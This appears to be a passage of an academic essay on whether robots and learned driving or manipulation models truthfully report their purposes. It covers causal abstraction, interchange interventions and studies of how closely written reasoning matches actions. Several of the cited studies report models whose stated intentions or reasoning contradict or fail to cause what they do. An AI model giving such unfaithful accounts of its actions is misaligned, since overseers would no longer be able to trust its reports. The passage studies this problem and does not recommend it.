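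For example, imagine a robot that can fetch either a ball or a cup. The explanation is that the owner's request sets the robot's goal, and that the robot goes to wherever the goal object is. Inside the robot are two units, u and v. If the owner asks for the ball, u = 2 and v = 0, and if she asks for the cup, u = 0 and v = 2. Let b be −1 if the ball is on the left and +1 if it is on the right, and let c describe the cup's position in the same way. The robot computes a steering signal,

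s = (u × b) + (v × c),

and goes right if s is positive and left if it is negative. The translation τ counts the goal as the ball when u is larger than v, and as the cup when v is larger than u.

Suppose the ball is on the left, the cup is on the right, and the owner asks for the ball. Then s = (2 × −1) + (0 × 1) = −2, and the robot goes left. Now an engineer sets u to 0 and v to 2 without changing the request. The signal becomes (0 × −1) + (2 × 1) = 2, and the robot goes right. The explanation gives the same result, because a robot whose goal is the cup should go to the cup. The two models also agree for both requests and all four arrangements of the objects, so the explanation is a causal abstraction of this robot.

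The robot might have another unit, w, that only controls what the robot says. Its value is +1 when the owner asks for the ball and −1 when she asks for the cup, so an engineer could read the robot's goal from w on every trip. But if the engineer set w to −1 during a trip to the ball, the robot would say it was fetching the cup and keep moving towards the ball. So w carries information about the goal, but it doesn't play the role that the goal has in the explanation.

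In a real network, nobody knows in advance which values stand for "cup". Researchers therefore run the network with one input, record part of its internal state, and insert that part into a run with a different input. For this robot, they would copy u and v from a run in which it is asked for the cup into a run in which it is asked for the ball. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the system does what the explanation implies, and it is 100 per cent for u and v.

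A goal may also be spread over several units, each of which represents other things too. Let g be +1 when the goal is the ball and −1 when it is the cup, and let m be +1 for fast and −1 for slow. Suppose two units in the network store p = g + m and q = g − m. A fast trip to the ball gives p = 2 and q = 0, and a fast trip to the cup gives p = 0 and q = −2. Half the sum of p and q represents the goal, which neither unit represents alone. To change the goal without changing the speed, an engineer has to change both units.

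Geiger and colleagues report something similar in a network that learned to compare two pairs of objects. It had to judge whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both contained matching objects or both contained different ones. A natural way to do this is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. Researchers could not find separate groups of units that represented these results until they rotated the space of the network's internal states, which amounts to using new combinations of units, like the half-sum of p and q.

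### When every algorithm fits every network

Once researchers may combine units in new ways, they have to decide which combinations to allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit, causal abstraction becomes trivial. Under five assumptions, they can map any algorithm for a task onto any network that performs it:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
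- Different inputs always lead to different states in every layer of the network, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there is some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the steps of the algorithm, in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the state of each layer still contains all the information about the input, so a complicated enough translation can compute what the algorithm would do and select a state that produces the matching output. Much of the computation then happens in the translation rather than in the network.

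For robots, this would remove the advantage of causal abstraction over matching behaviour. Suppose a robot always goes to the dirtiest room. One explanation is that its network compares the amounts of dirt. Another is that the network works out where dirt would most annoy the owner, which happens to be the same room. If the network meets the assumptions, each explanation will be a causal abstraction of it under some translation. Someone could then truthfully tell the owner that her robot is concerned about her annoyance, although nothing in how it learned or works involves her.

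Sutter and colleagues show that the problem also arises in practice. In one experiment, they had language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. Only the larger models learned to do this. But with flexible translations, the researchers could fit an algorithm for the task almost perfectly to models of every size before training, when their parameters were random. A model with random parameters has learned no algorithm, so such a fit is no evidence that a model uses this one.

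Restricting the translations to linear ones, such as rotations, helped, because the fit then improved as the largest model learned the task and came close to perfect only after training. But linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy at the task, which suggests that the translation was supplying part of the solution. Geiger and colleagues also mention small networks that store sequences of symbols in a way no linear translation can capture, so a search limited to linear translations could miss a goal that is there.

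Geiger and colleagues accept that unrestricted translations describe a genuine but minimal sense in which a system implements an algorithm. For any change to the algorithm, some change to the system would in principle have the same effect. But they deny that every such description is a good explanation. People see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training. A description helps with this only if new inputs affect the same internal states in the same way.

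They illustrate this with a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces. If she does so by checking each pair and comparing the results, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A contrived translation fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues found this weakness in one of their own translations, which failed on sentences with names it had not been fitted to.

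Engineers could therefore test a robot in two stages. They would first use requests for balls and cups to find the internal state that seems to stand for the goal. Then, without adjusting the translation, they would copy that state from a run in which the robot was asked for a book into another run, and see whether the robot goes to the book. A translation that fitted only the balls and cups would be unlikely to pass, though passing would not prove that the explanation holds everywhere. The translation must stay fixed for the new request because people wanted it in order to know what the robot would do in situations they had not seen.

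The table robot has an internal goal only if the definition is generous enough to count replacing its whole table with a table for cups as "changing its goal to the cup". The replacement table already contains every movement the robot should make, so the engineer has supplied the solution herself. For a new object she would have to write another table, whereas the planning robot needs only a different word in the same place.

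### Accuracy and completeness

Arnold and colleagues argue that an explanation can meet the demand for mapping without describing the robot's whole mechanism, as long as the causes it mentions are the real ones. They say that no explanation can include every cause, and that which causes it should mention depends on the interests of the people asking. In their view, people who have no time for a software audit still deserve more than a slogan unconnected to how the robot works.

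Zerilli distinguishes the same two properties, calling an explanation complete if it covers all of a system's internal workings and realistic if it is faithful to how the system computes its results. Much of his case is against completeness. He argues that the council's residents don't need brain scans, and that a list of all a network's calculations would hide what a prisoner wants to know. Arnold and colleagues could accept all of this, and they disagree with him only about whether a short explanation may also be unfaithful.

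"I'm looking for the ball" can be both short and accurate. If the owner wants more, the robot can add that it last saw the ball in the corner, and an engineer can ask which component stored that sighting. Each answer adds detail without contradicting the one before. If the robot had gone to the corner out of habit, adding that it loves ball games would make the error worse.

An explanation can still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the robot takes a detour through the bedroom because its manufacturer has also instructed it to map the house. "I'm looking for the ball" is true of the trip as a whole, but it is the wrong answer to "why did you come through the bedroom?" The owner will conclude that the robot thought the ball might be there, and she may start closing the bedroom door when the ball is in the kitchen, expecting this not to affect the robot. Even a short answer has to include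 the reason for the particular choice she is asking about.

A simplified explanation is often not strictly true. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* points out that idealised scientific models can provide real understanding of their subjects even though they misrepresent them. "It goes to the dirtiest room" may be such a simplification if the robot also gives a little weight to distance. The owner loses nothing by ignoring distance in a small flat where it never changes which room the robot chooses, but in a large house the same sentence will mislead her, so the robot should mention distance too.

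Geiger and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a simple algorithm fits a network on all but a few inputs. Another algorithm could fit perfectly by building in those exceptions, but the simple one may explain more because it lets us describe them as errors. If a robot looking for the ball sometimes drives to a red cushion, we could say that it seeks balls and mistakes the cushion for one, or that it seeks balls and red cushions. Engineers can find out which description is better by checking what the robot does after it reaches the cushion. If it mistook the cushion for a ball, it should resume its search once its camera gets a clear view, whereas a robot that was seeking the cushion has no reason to continue.

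## Can robots run by learned networks report their purposes truthfully?

Many robots now store no goal that an engineer could read, because a neural network turns their camera images and instructions directly into movements. Some of these networks also write a few sentences about what the robot is going to do. A network can learn to produce sensible sentences and sensible movements without the sentences having much to do with how the robot moves. So if a robot writes "pick up the soup" and then picks up the soup, the match doesn't show that the sentence is a truthful account of its purpose.

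### How a robot learns to write out a plan

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet to answer questions about pictures. Engineers then train it on demonstrations, which pair an instruction with recorded camera images and movements. The network learns to copy the demonstrator's movement in each situation. Some models output movements in the same units they use for text, while others use a separate part, the action head, to generate a short stretch of continuous movement.

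This training doesn't give the network any reasons that it could report. To get written plans, engineers have to add text to the demonstrations. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, used the AI model Gemini to divide videos of the demonstrations into steps and describe each step. They then trained a robot model to write all the steps of its task, the steps it has finished and its current step. The robot model's sentences therefore imitate Gemini's descriptions of people's demonstrations. They may also describe what is happening inside the network, but the training doesn't test whether they do.

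Learning to write such text can make a robot better at its tasks even if it writes nothing while it works. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested three possible reasons. The text might teach the network to represent useful features of a scene, such as where the objects are. It might provide easier problems to learn first, or it might just give the network more computation before each movement. They trained several versions of the same robot models and ran 121,500 simulated and 444 physical trials.

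One version learned from examples that only sometimes included written reasoning, so it could act without writing any. It succeeded at about 90 per cent of a standard set of simulated tasks, roughly as often as a version that wrote out its reasoning every time. Adding meaningless tokens instead of reasoning didn't help, which counts against the idea that extra computation is enough to improve performance. On a physical robot, the version that wrote out its reasoning did best. Two versions that had learned from written reasoning but produced none still beat the ordinary model, and they ran about three times as fast as the one that wrote.

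Better performance is therefore weak evidence that the text reports what determined a movement. Learning to write "the carrot is left of the pot" may have made the network better at locating carrots, and it keeps that ability even when it writes no text.

### Agreement, causation and grounding

Suppose a household robot writes, "The ball is in the corner, so I am going there to fetch it." The text agrees with the action if the robot then goes to the corner for the ball. The meaning of the text causes the action if changing "ball" to "cup" would send the robot to the cup. The text is grounded if the robot's camera shows a ball in the corner.

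Text can have any of these properties without the others. If the owner's instruction produces both the sentence and the movement, the two will agree even if the sentence doesn't affect the movement. The delivery robot's amber light agrees with its turns for the same reason.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that driving models' stated intentions do not always match their actions. They tested the models in a simulator with pedestrians, stopped cars, traffic lights and stop signs, and compared each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep going with what the car did. The two matched in 74 to 100 per cent of cases for a model called ORION, depending on the situation, but in as few as 13 per cent for Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo tended to brake early, so it was still stating an intention to slow down when the car was already crawling.

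Nguyen and colleagues then took a text that had accompanied braking in ORION and substituted it for the original text at every step of a drive on an empty road, keeping everything else the same. It shortened the car's predicted path at 81.9 per cent of the steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. So ORION's text influences its driving, but apparently not through its meaning. A passenger who read that the car was slowing for a pedestrian would usually predict its behaviour correctly, but the text would give her little reason to think the car slowed because of the pedestrian.

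Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the content of the text. On the same empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds, while text about accelerating lengthened its predicted path. These effects may be larger than on real roads, because Alpamayo learned from real camera images and the simulator's unfamiliar ones may have made it rely more on the text.

ORION's text also mentioned things that weren't there. This happened 60 to 72 per cent of the time in scenes with pedestrians, compared with 3 to 21 per cent for the two Alpamayo models in the study. Learning to drive may weaken a model's answers about a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about causes than the general-purpose models they were built from.

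A model's reasoning and its answer can agree without being grounded in the model's input. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that describes a bicycle in a photograph as yellow, apparently because there is a yellow bus nearby. The model's final answer follows from its reasoning, but both are wrong about the bicycle.

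A robot's text can explain its action even when it describes things that aren't there. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck while generating text about nonexistent speed bumps and animals, and it did not finish the route in any of four trials. When the researchers inserted text telling it to accelerate, it finished every time. "Stopping for an animal" could well have been the true reason the car stopped, even though there was no animal. Arnold and colleagues want a causal explanation to include the picture of the surroundings that the robot acted on, and here that picture included the imaginary animal.

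### When changing the text changes the movement

DeepThinkVLA is a robot model that controls a simulated arm. At each turn it writes a short text about the scene and its next step, then produces ten movements at once. Two studies of the model seem to disagree about whether this text matters.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, used a simulated table on which the robot could do any of ten tasks, so only language could specify which one to do. With the right instruction, the robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. When the instruction named the wrong object and the robot wrote its text from that instruction, success fell to 11.5 per cent. The researchers then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the text the robot would have written for the right one. Success rose to 59.3 per cent, improving on all ten tasks. Text that only restated what the camera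 showed could not have produced this improvement.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, kept the instruction correct and changed the robot's text. The robot succeeded in 86 of 100 episodes with its own text, 89 with corrected text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text, differences small enough to be due to chance. In a larger test of 1,509 episodes, a second network steered the robot's writing towards true statements. This raised the accuracy of the robot's claims about whether it was holding something from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but its success rate barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent.

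After the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, its gripper moved as stated 9.0 per cent of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9 per cent of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. Some of the statements followed by no movement may have been early rather than false, since a robot that writes "grasp the pot" may still be reaching for it. The statements about releasing are harder to excuse, because the gripper closed after them nearly three times as often as it opened.

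The results are compatible because the inserted text was the only thing that named the right object in the first study, while in the second the robot could get its goal from the instruction regardless of the text. Trinh and colleagues also found that when the instruction was right but the text named the wrong objects, success fell by about 20 percentage points in tasks where language alone set the goal, and by only 3 to 6 points in three other sets of tasks. DeepThinkVLA's text can therefore help determine which object the arm reaches for, but it is a poor guide to what the gripper is about to do.

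Karnik and colleagues, studying Alpamayo 1.5, reached the same conclusion as Nguyen and colleagues by a different method. Steering the model's text towards true statements reduced the collision rate from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent in 300 difficult simulated drives. In one scene, the model had written that the car could proceed because the light for straight-ahead traffic was green, but the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With corrected text, the car slowed to a stop.

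There is less evidence from physical robots. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Zawalski and colleagues used people's feedback to rewrite a robot's reasoning, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent. Such a large improvement suggests that the content of the reasoning text mattered, although the results for ORION show why researchers should also try shuffled text.

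The influence of a text may also depend on when the network settles on an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) moved reasoning from one decision into another, using 396 mismatched pairs. The agents, which were not robots, mostly favoured the action that matched the transplanted reasoning. But changes to the text had less influence as the agents' preference for an action grew stronger. If robots work the same way, the last sentences of a long plan may describe a choice the network has already made.

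### Checking a plan against its outcome

A robot may write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. In the experiments by Wu, Li and colleagues, the written plans for familiar tasks were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. For example, a robot wrote that it needed to pick up the soup and then picked up the cream cheese.

Wu, Li and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, but the mismatch alone doesn't show that the robot misreported its purpose. It may have been reaching for the soup and missed, as the patient in Rosenblueth and colleagues' example spills the water while trying to drink it. Or it may have been reaching for the cream cheese from the start. Moving the cream cheese out of reach would help distinguish these possibilities. A robot trying for the soup should then usually get it, or at least close its gripper near it.

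Their remedy is a check called SEAL, which runs while the robot works:

1. After writing its next step, the robot model generates ten possible sequences of movements.
2. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
3. A separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the written step and answers yes or no.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

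With this check, the robot succeeded at 94 to 97 per cent of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, it did up to 15 percentage points better than earlier methods. When the background and the camera's viewpoint changed, its success rate fell to 45 per cent, over 17 points better than the next-best method.

With SEAL, an explanation can also truthfully say that the written step helps to cause the robot's movement. The network alone might write "pick up the soup" and move for unrelated reasons. SEAL has the robot carry out a sequence partly because GPT-4o judged that it would fulfil the written step, so a different step could have led to a different choice, whatever role the text plays inside the network. This link depends on the quality of the predictions and of GPT-4o's judgements. All the tests took place in simulation, where the robot could try out each sequence in a copy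 of the simulation. A physical robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital replica instead, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges fine contact between gripper and object.

### Training a driving model to mean what it writes

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, ask for more than agreement between text and action. They distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. In their driving model, the text has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification, and a manoeuvre such as "turn right". In a faithful model, each part would determine the next, and the manoeuvre would determine the car's path:

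camera images → description → justification → manoeuvre → path.

A model is called mechanistically faithful if replacing any part changes what comes after it, and earlier parts can affect the path only through later ones. For example, if someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the images would have led it to stay in its lane.

Taken literally, this is too strict for explaining a purpose. A car needs its cameras to steer round a bend after it has decided to turn, and a robot that truthfully writes "I am fetching the ball" still has to look at the ball while it closes its gripper. The text needs the right connection to the goal, but it doesn't have to be the only thing that guides each movement.

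Foutter and colleagues first examined whether better driving goes with better reasoning. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator compared the reasoning texts an Alpamayo model produced before and after reinforcement learning. The later model often predicted a better path even when its text was no better, had no basis in the scene, or was worse. The researchers therefore found no clear link between the quality of the text and the improvement in driving.

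Because the researchers considered interventions on the text impractical as a training goal, they used a weaker test that checks only for contradictions. They had Gemini judge whether the items in each of five pairs, such as the images and the description, were consistent with each other. On 100 examples, its verdicts matched the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then used Gemini's verdicts to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, which made the same judgements with 87 per cent accuracy. Finally, they rewarded a driving model both for outputs that Pinocchio judged consistent and for following the path a human driver had taken.

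The table shows how often the text passed each test in about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Training used about 100,000 scenes from the United States. One comparison model was rewarded only for its path, and another was rewarded when an AI judge found that its reasoning matched an expert's.

| Consistent pair | Before reinforcement learning | Path reward only | Expert-match reward | Pinocchio reward |
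|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

The Pinocchio model was the most consistent overall, mainly because its path matched its text better, although the expert-match model's text was better grounded. The Pinocchio model's text still contained at least one contradiction in more than a third of the scenes. Its average path error was about 4 per cent larger than that of the model trained only on paths. Gemini generated both the labels for training Pinocchio and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce output that Gemini scores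 highly.

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. To test this, they edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio model both identified the hazard in its text and responded to it appropriately in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. With so few scenes, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement and conclude that training for faithfulness makes driving models more robust.

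The researchers prove that, with perfect judges, a mechanistically faithful model would pass all their consistency tests, but they acknowledge that passing is not enough to show faithfulness. A network could compute its path in some other way and write text that fits. The proof also assumes that each part leads to a sensible next part. A car that reliably turned left whenever its text said "right" would fail the tests, even though its text caused its turns. To find out whether the Pinocchio model's agreement improved because its text influences its driving more strongly, someone would need to replace the text, as Nguyen and colleagues did with ORION's.

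### Reasoning without words

Other robots reason in internal states that they never turn into text. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for controlling movement. A step such as "pick up the cup" may cover many separate movements, and it leaves out most of the geometry that the arm needs at each moment. Their model instead produces a set of vectors, or lists of numbers, which they call continuous thoughts, and uses them when generating its movements. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model must also predict the right movements from the same thoughts, which encourages the model to produce thoughts that another network can use.

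Compared with π0.5, the model that often reached for an object's old place in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method raised average success on parts of tasks by 40.4 per cent on one physical robot and 26.3 per cent on another. In simulated tests where objects were moved, the method's average success was 39.3 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for π0.5.

An owner can't read these thoughts. A copy of the network can use them, which shows that they contain information useful for acting, but not what that information is about. Engineers could train a program to translate the thoughts into sentences, but they would have to test the translation by swapping thoughts between requests, as with the internal units of the robot that fetches a ball or a cup. A robot that also writes text needs the same kind of test, because text that is easier to read isn't necessarily a better report of the robot's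 purpose.

### Plans decoded from a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside a network that had never learned to write any, as they report in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one careless move can make a level impossible to finish. The network learned from 250 million moves, without a built-in planner or an explicit model of the game.

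Bush and colleagues guessed that such a network might keep track, for every square, of the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that weigh the network's internal activity, to predict both. These probes did far better than similar probes that used only the board. If the two kinds had done equally well, the probes might have been computing the plan themselves instead of detecting it in the network.

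Together, the answers form routes from boxes to targets. The researchers saw these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes change when the first route was blocked. When they made the player wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan predicted its later actions better.

The researchers then changed the network's plans in levels they had designed with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's state at squares on the short route, along with a pattern pointing towards the start of the long route. They did this in 200 levels where the player had to choose its own route and 200 where it had to choose a route for a box. They counted an attempt as successful only if the player took the long route and still solved the level.

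| Route changed | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| A box's | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Changing the supposed plan changed the behaviour in the expected way, which is much stronger evidence for a mapping than a correct description of the player's moves would be. An engineer could truthfully explain a move as part of a route for pushing a particular box to a particular target.

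The experiment shows less about the player's purpose. The player took a longer route but still put the boxes on the targets, so the researchers had changed its plan but not its apparent goal. Similarly, decoding the agent's route in CoinRun's training levels would not have shown whether it was trying to reach the coin or the end of the level.

A network that plays Sokoban is also unusually easy to decode. Each square of the board has its own place in the network's state, and the researchers knew which facts about a square would be useful for planning. A robot arm in a kitchen has no such grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another simple game and in a second type of network, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

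### A world model is not yet a purpose

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, which they define as an estimate of the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Their theorem applies when the agent can fully observe its environment, the environment has a finite number of states that are all reachable from one another, and the probabilities don't change.

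Let P be the true probability of some result and P̂ the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. The agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and succeeds at each sequence at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose a door opens on half of all pushes, so P = 0.5. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle sequences of 51 subgoals, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With 201 subgoals, it is at most 0.05. An agent half as successful as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) must handle 101 subgoals to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

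The proof works by giving the agent goals it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and seeing which it chooses. Suppose a robot can complete an errand either by opening the sticking door on its first push or by using a lift that works 40 per cent of the time. If it chooses the door, and it is good at choosing, the door probably opens on the first push more than 40 per cent of the time. Repeating this with alternatives that work more or less often narrows down the probability.

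In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also prove that an agent that only has to achieve results in its next step doesn't need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe their whole environment and to agents that act randomly.

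A robot can use the same world model for many purposes. Knowing that the hall door sticks helps a vacuum robot whether it is heading for crumbs or for its dock. The model can support an answer to "what would have happened if you had gone through the hall?", but not to "why did you go to the kitchen?" Richens and colleagues' method shows this because the observer has to give the agent its goals in order to extract the model. They contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer is trying to find the goal.

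The theorem also concerns only the robot's policy, not how the robot uses its model, so it would apply equally to a table robot with entries for enough different goals. An observer could extract the door's probability from that robot's choices, although nothing inside the robot would use the probability to plan.

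## Do explanations of purpose help people?

A robot can truthfully tell its owner that it is looking for a ball, and the explanation may still not help her. She may want to predict what the robot will do in a situation she hasn't seen, to feel that she understands it, to know how far to trust it, or to share a room with it without getting in its way. An explanation that helps with one of these aims may not help with the others, and most experiments measure only one or two of them.

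### What people take a statement of purpose to mean

The owner's expectations after hearing "it is looking for the ball" depend on what she takes the sentence to mean. Many researchers think that people can talk about a robot's wants and beliefs without believing that it has any. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compare this to watching a cartoon in which Donald Duck chases two chipmunks who are after his pancakes. Viewers understand what he wants without believing that he exists.

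Attributing a goal to a robot seems to involve more than talking about it. An owner can attribute a goal to her robot while watching it in silence, and she can say "it wants to annoy me" as a joke without attributing that goal to it. The obvious alternative is that attributing a goal means believing the robot has it, in which case she can't attribute the goal and stay neutral about whether it is real. But she might merely accept the goal as a working assumption, as people accept a premise for the sake of argument. The difference might show if a robot that seemed to be after a ball drove straight past it. An owner who had only assumed the goal might simply drop the assumption, while one who believed the robot wanted the ball would be more likely to conclude that it hadn't seen the ball.

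Thellman and colleagues showed 90 students pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed either by a person or by a humanoid robot. The students judged the behaviours to be similarly intentional and controllable in both cases. They also mostly agreed on which explanations were plausible, but they judged goals and lasting dispositions differently for the robot than for the person. So a robot's goal may not explain its behaviour to people in quite the same way as a person's goal does.

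Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that the usual questionnaires measure only half of Dennett's intentional stance. They test whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on them. The most developed questionnaire, InStance, has 34 short picture stories about the humanoid robot iCub. In one, the robot leans towards a card player who has looked away. Participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards" and a description of the robot briefly losing its balance. Their answers may show whether they are willing to describe the robot in terms of what it wants, but not what they expect it to do next.

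Two people can agree about what a robot wants and still predict different behaviour. In Datteri's example, a vacuum robot's battery light comes on and the robot turns towards the kitchen, where its dock is. One observer assumes that it will do whatever is most rational for a robot that wants to recharge. Another assumes that it follows a fixed rule of turning towards the room where it believes the dock is whenever it wants to recharge. Both expect it to go to the kitchen. But suppose that the nearer of two kitchen doors is shut and the other is open. The first observer will expect a detour, and the second may expect the robot to stop at the shut door. If they are told only that the robot wants to recharge, they can't tell which prediction is right.

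Psychologists can test whether people assume an agent acts rationally. Datteri describes a 1995 experiment in which one-year-olds repeatedly watched a ball curve around an obstacle to reach a point. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants were more surprised to see the ball take the familiar curve than a straight path they had never seen. This suggests they expected the ball to reach its goal efficiently. Datteri asks whether researchers could adapt the task for robots. They might show adults a robot driving around a box to its dock, remove the box, and ask which way the robot will go.

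### How people rate explanations of purpose

People seem to like explanations that mention a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 54 people watched 14 short traffic scenes and explained in their own words what one of the cars did. Another 382 people rated the explanations, and judged those written to give the car's purpose significantly better than those written as counterfactuals. The best predictor of how good and how trustworthy they found an explanation was how much it seemed to be about purpose. People referred to mental states just as often when they thought a car was driving itself as when they thought a person was driving.

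The instructions may account for some of the difference. For the purpose explanations, writers had to say why the car took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal". For the counterfactuals, they had to list changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, and a reader could find such a list unsatisfying as an explanation even if it was accurate.

Gyevnar and colleagues chose that kind of counterfactual deliberately, because it usually leaves out the reason for an action. If a car stops for pedestrians, saying that it would not have stopped if they had not been crossing identifies what triggered the stop. Saying that it would otherwise have run them over suggests why stopping was worthwhile. But this second statement would also be true of a car that stopped for a red light and never detected the pedestrians. It explains the stop only if the danger to the pedestrians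 played a part in the car's decision.

The explanations came from people who had watched the scenes, not from the cars' software, and the raters could not check whether the explanations matched the cars' actual purposes. The ratings therefore measure how convincing people found the explanations, and a false explanation might have scored as well as a true one.

People also seem to value a statement of purpose less when they already know the purpose, as the owner did in Wang and colleagues' dishwasher example. In the traffic scenes, people had to work out the purpose.

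Gyevnar and colleagues give a reason why knowing a purpose could also help people predict behaviour. A driver who intends to get home will take another road if the usual one is closed, so someone who knows the intention can predict where the driver will end up even if the route changes. If this is right, a statement of purpose should help people most in circumstances they haven't seen before, though ratings can't show whether it does.

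### Passers-by predict a robot's next choice

Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested prediction directly in *What Would I Do If...?*, with a robot that tried to get people to talk to it. The robot worked unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for 32 hours over four days. It scored each person it detected on its confidence in the detection and on how engaged they seemed, judging by their distance and gaze. If the highest-scoring person passed a threshold, the robot waved at them and greeted them. Otherwise it addressed nobody in particular.

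The robot showed a picture of its last decision to anyone who used its tablet. Ninety-two participants had not met the robot before, and the program randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group read only what the robot had done, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." The second also read a reason, for instance that Person A was looking at the robot. The third read the reason and a counterfactual, for instance that the robot would have tried Person B if Person A had not been looking.

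Everyone then imagined another person, Bob, standing two metres away in the same scene. The question changed one fact about Bob, and for the groups that had been given a reason, it was the kind of fact the reason had mentioned. Participants chose one of three possible decisions or "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0.

| Group | People | Average score | Standard deviation |
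|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Reason | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Choosing among the three decisions at random would score −0.33 on average, so even the first group did better than guessing. The group with a reason gave about seven more right answers than wrong ones, compared with about two more in the group with only a description and about one more in the group that also read a counterfactual.

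These differences are small. Love and colleagues report from a regression that the reason significantly improved prediction and that adding the counterfactual significantly worsened it. But the first two averages differ by 0.17, and the standard deviations in the table imply a standard error of about 0.23 for that difference, so a simple comparison of the averages would not distinguish it from chance. The same is true of the difference of 0.20 between the second and third groups. The researchers calculated that a study of this size had only about a three-in-four chance of detecting an effect as large as they expected, and the comparison between the second and third groups had even less power. It would be too early to conclude that reasons help or that counterfactuals hurt.

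Love and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual could do harm by giving people too much to read or by implying a purpose the robot doesn't have. If the robot says it would have chosen Person C had Person C been more engaged, a reader may conclude that it wanted to talk to Person C and settled for Person A. The robot has no such preference, since it goes to whoever scores highest.

The experiment doesn't directly test explanations of purpose, because all three groups read the robot's goal in the sentence "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." The reasons concerned gaze, distance, engagement and the robot's confidence in what it had detected. The experiment compared people who knew the goal with people who also knew one of the conditions that guided the robot's choice.

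### Demonstrations that convey what a robot values

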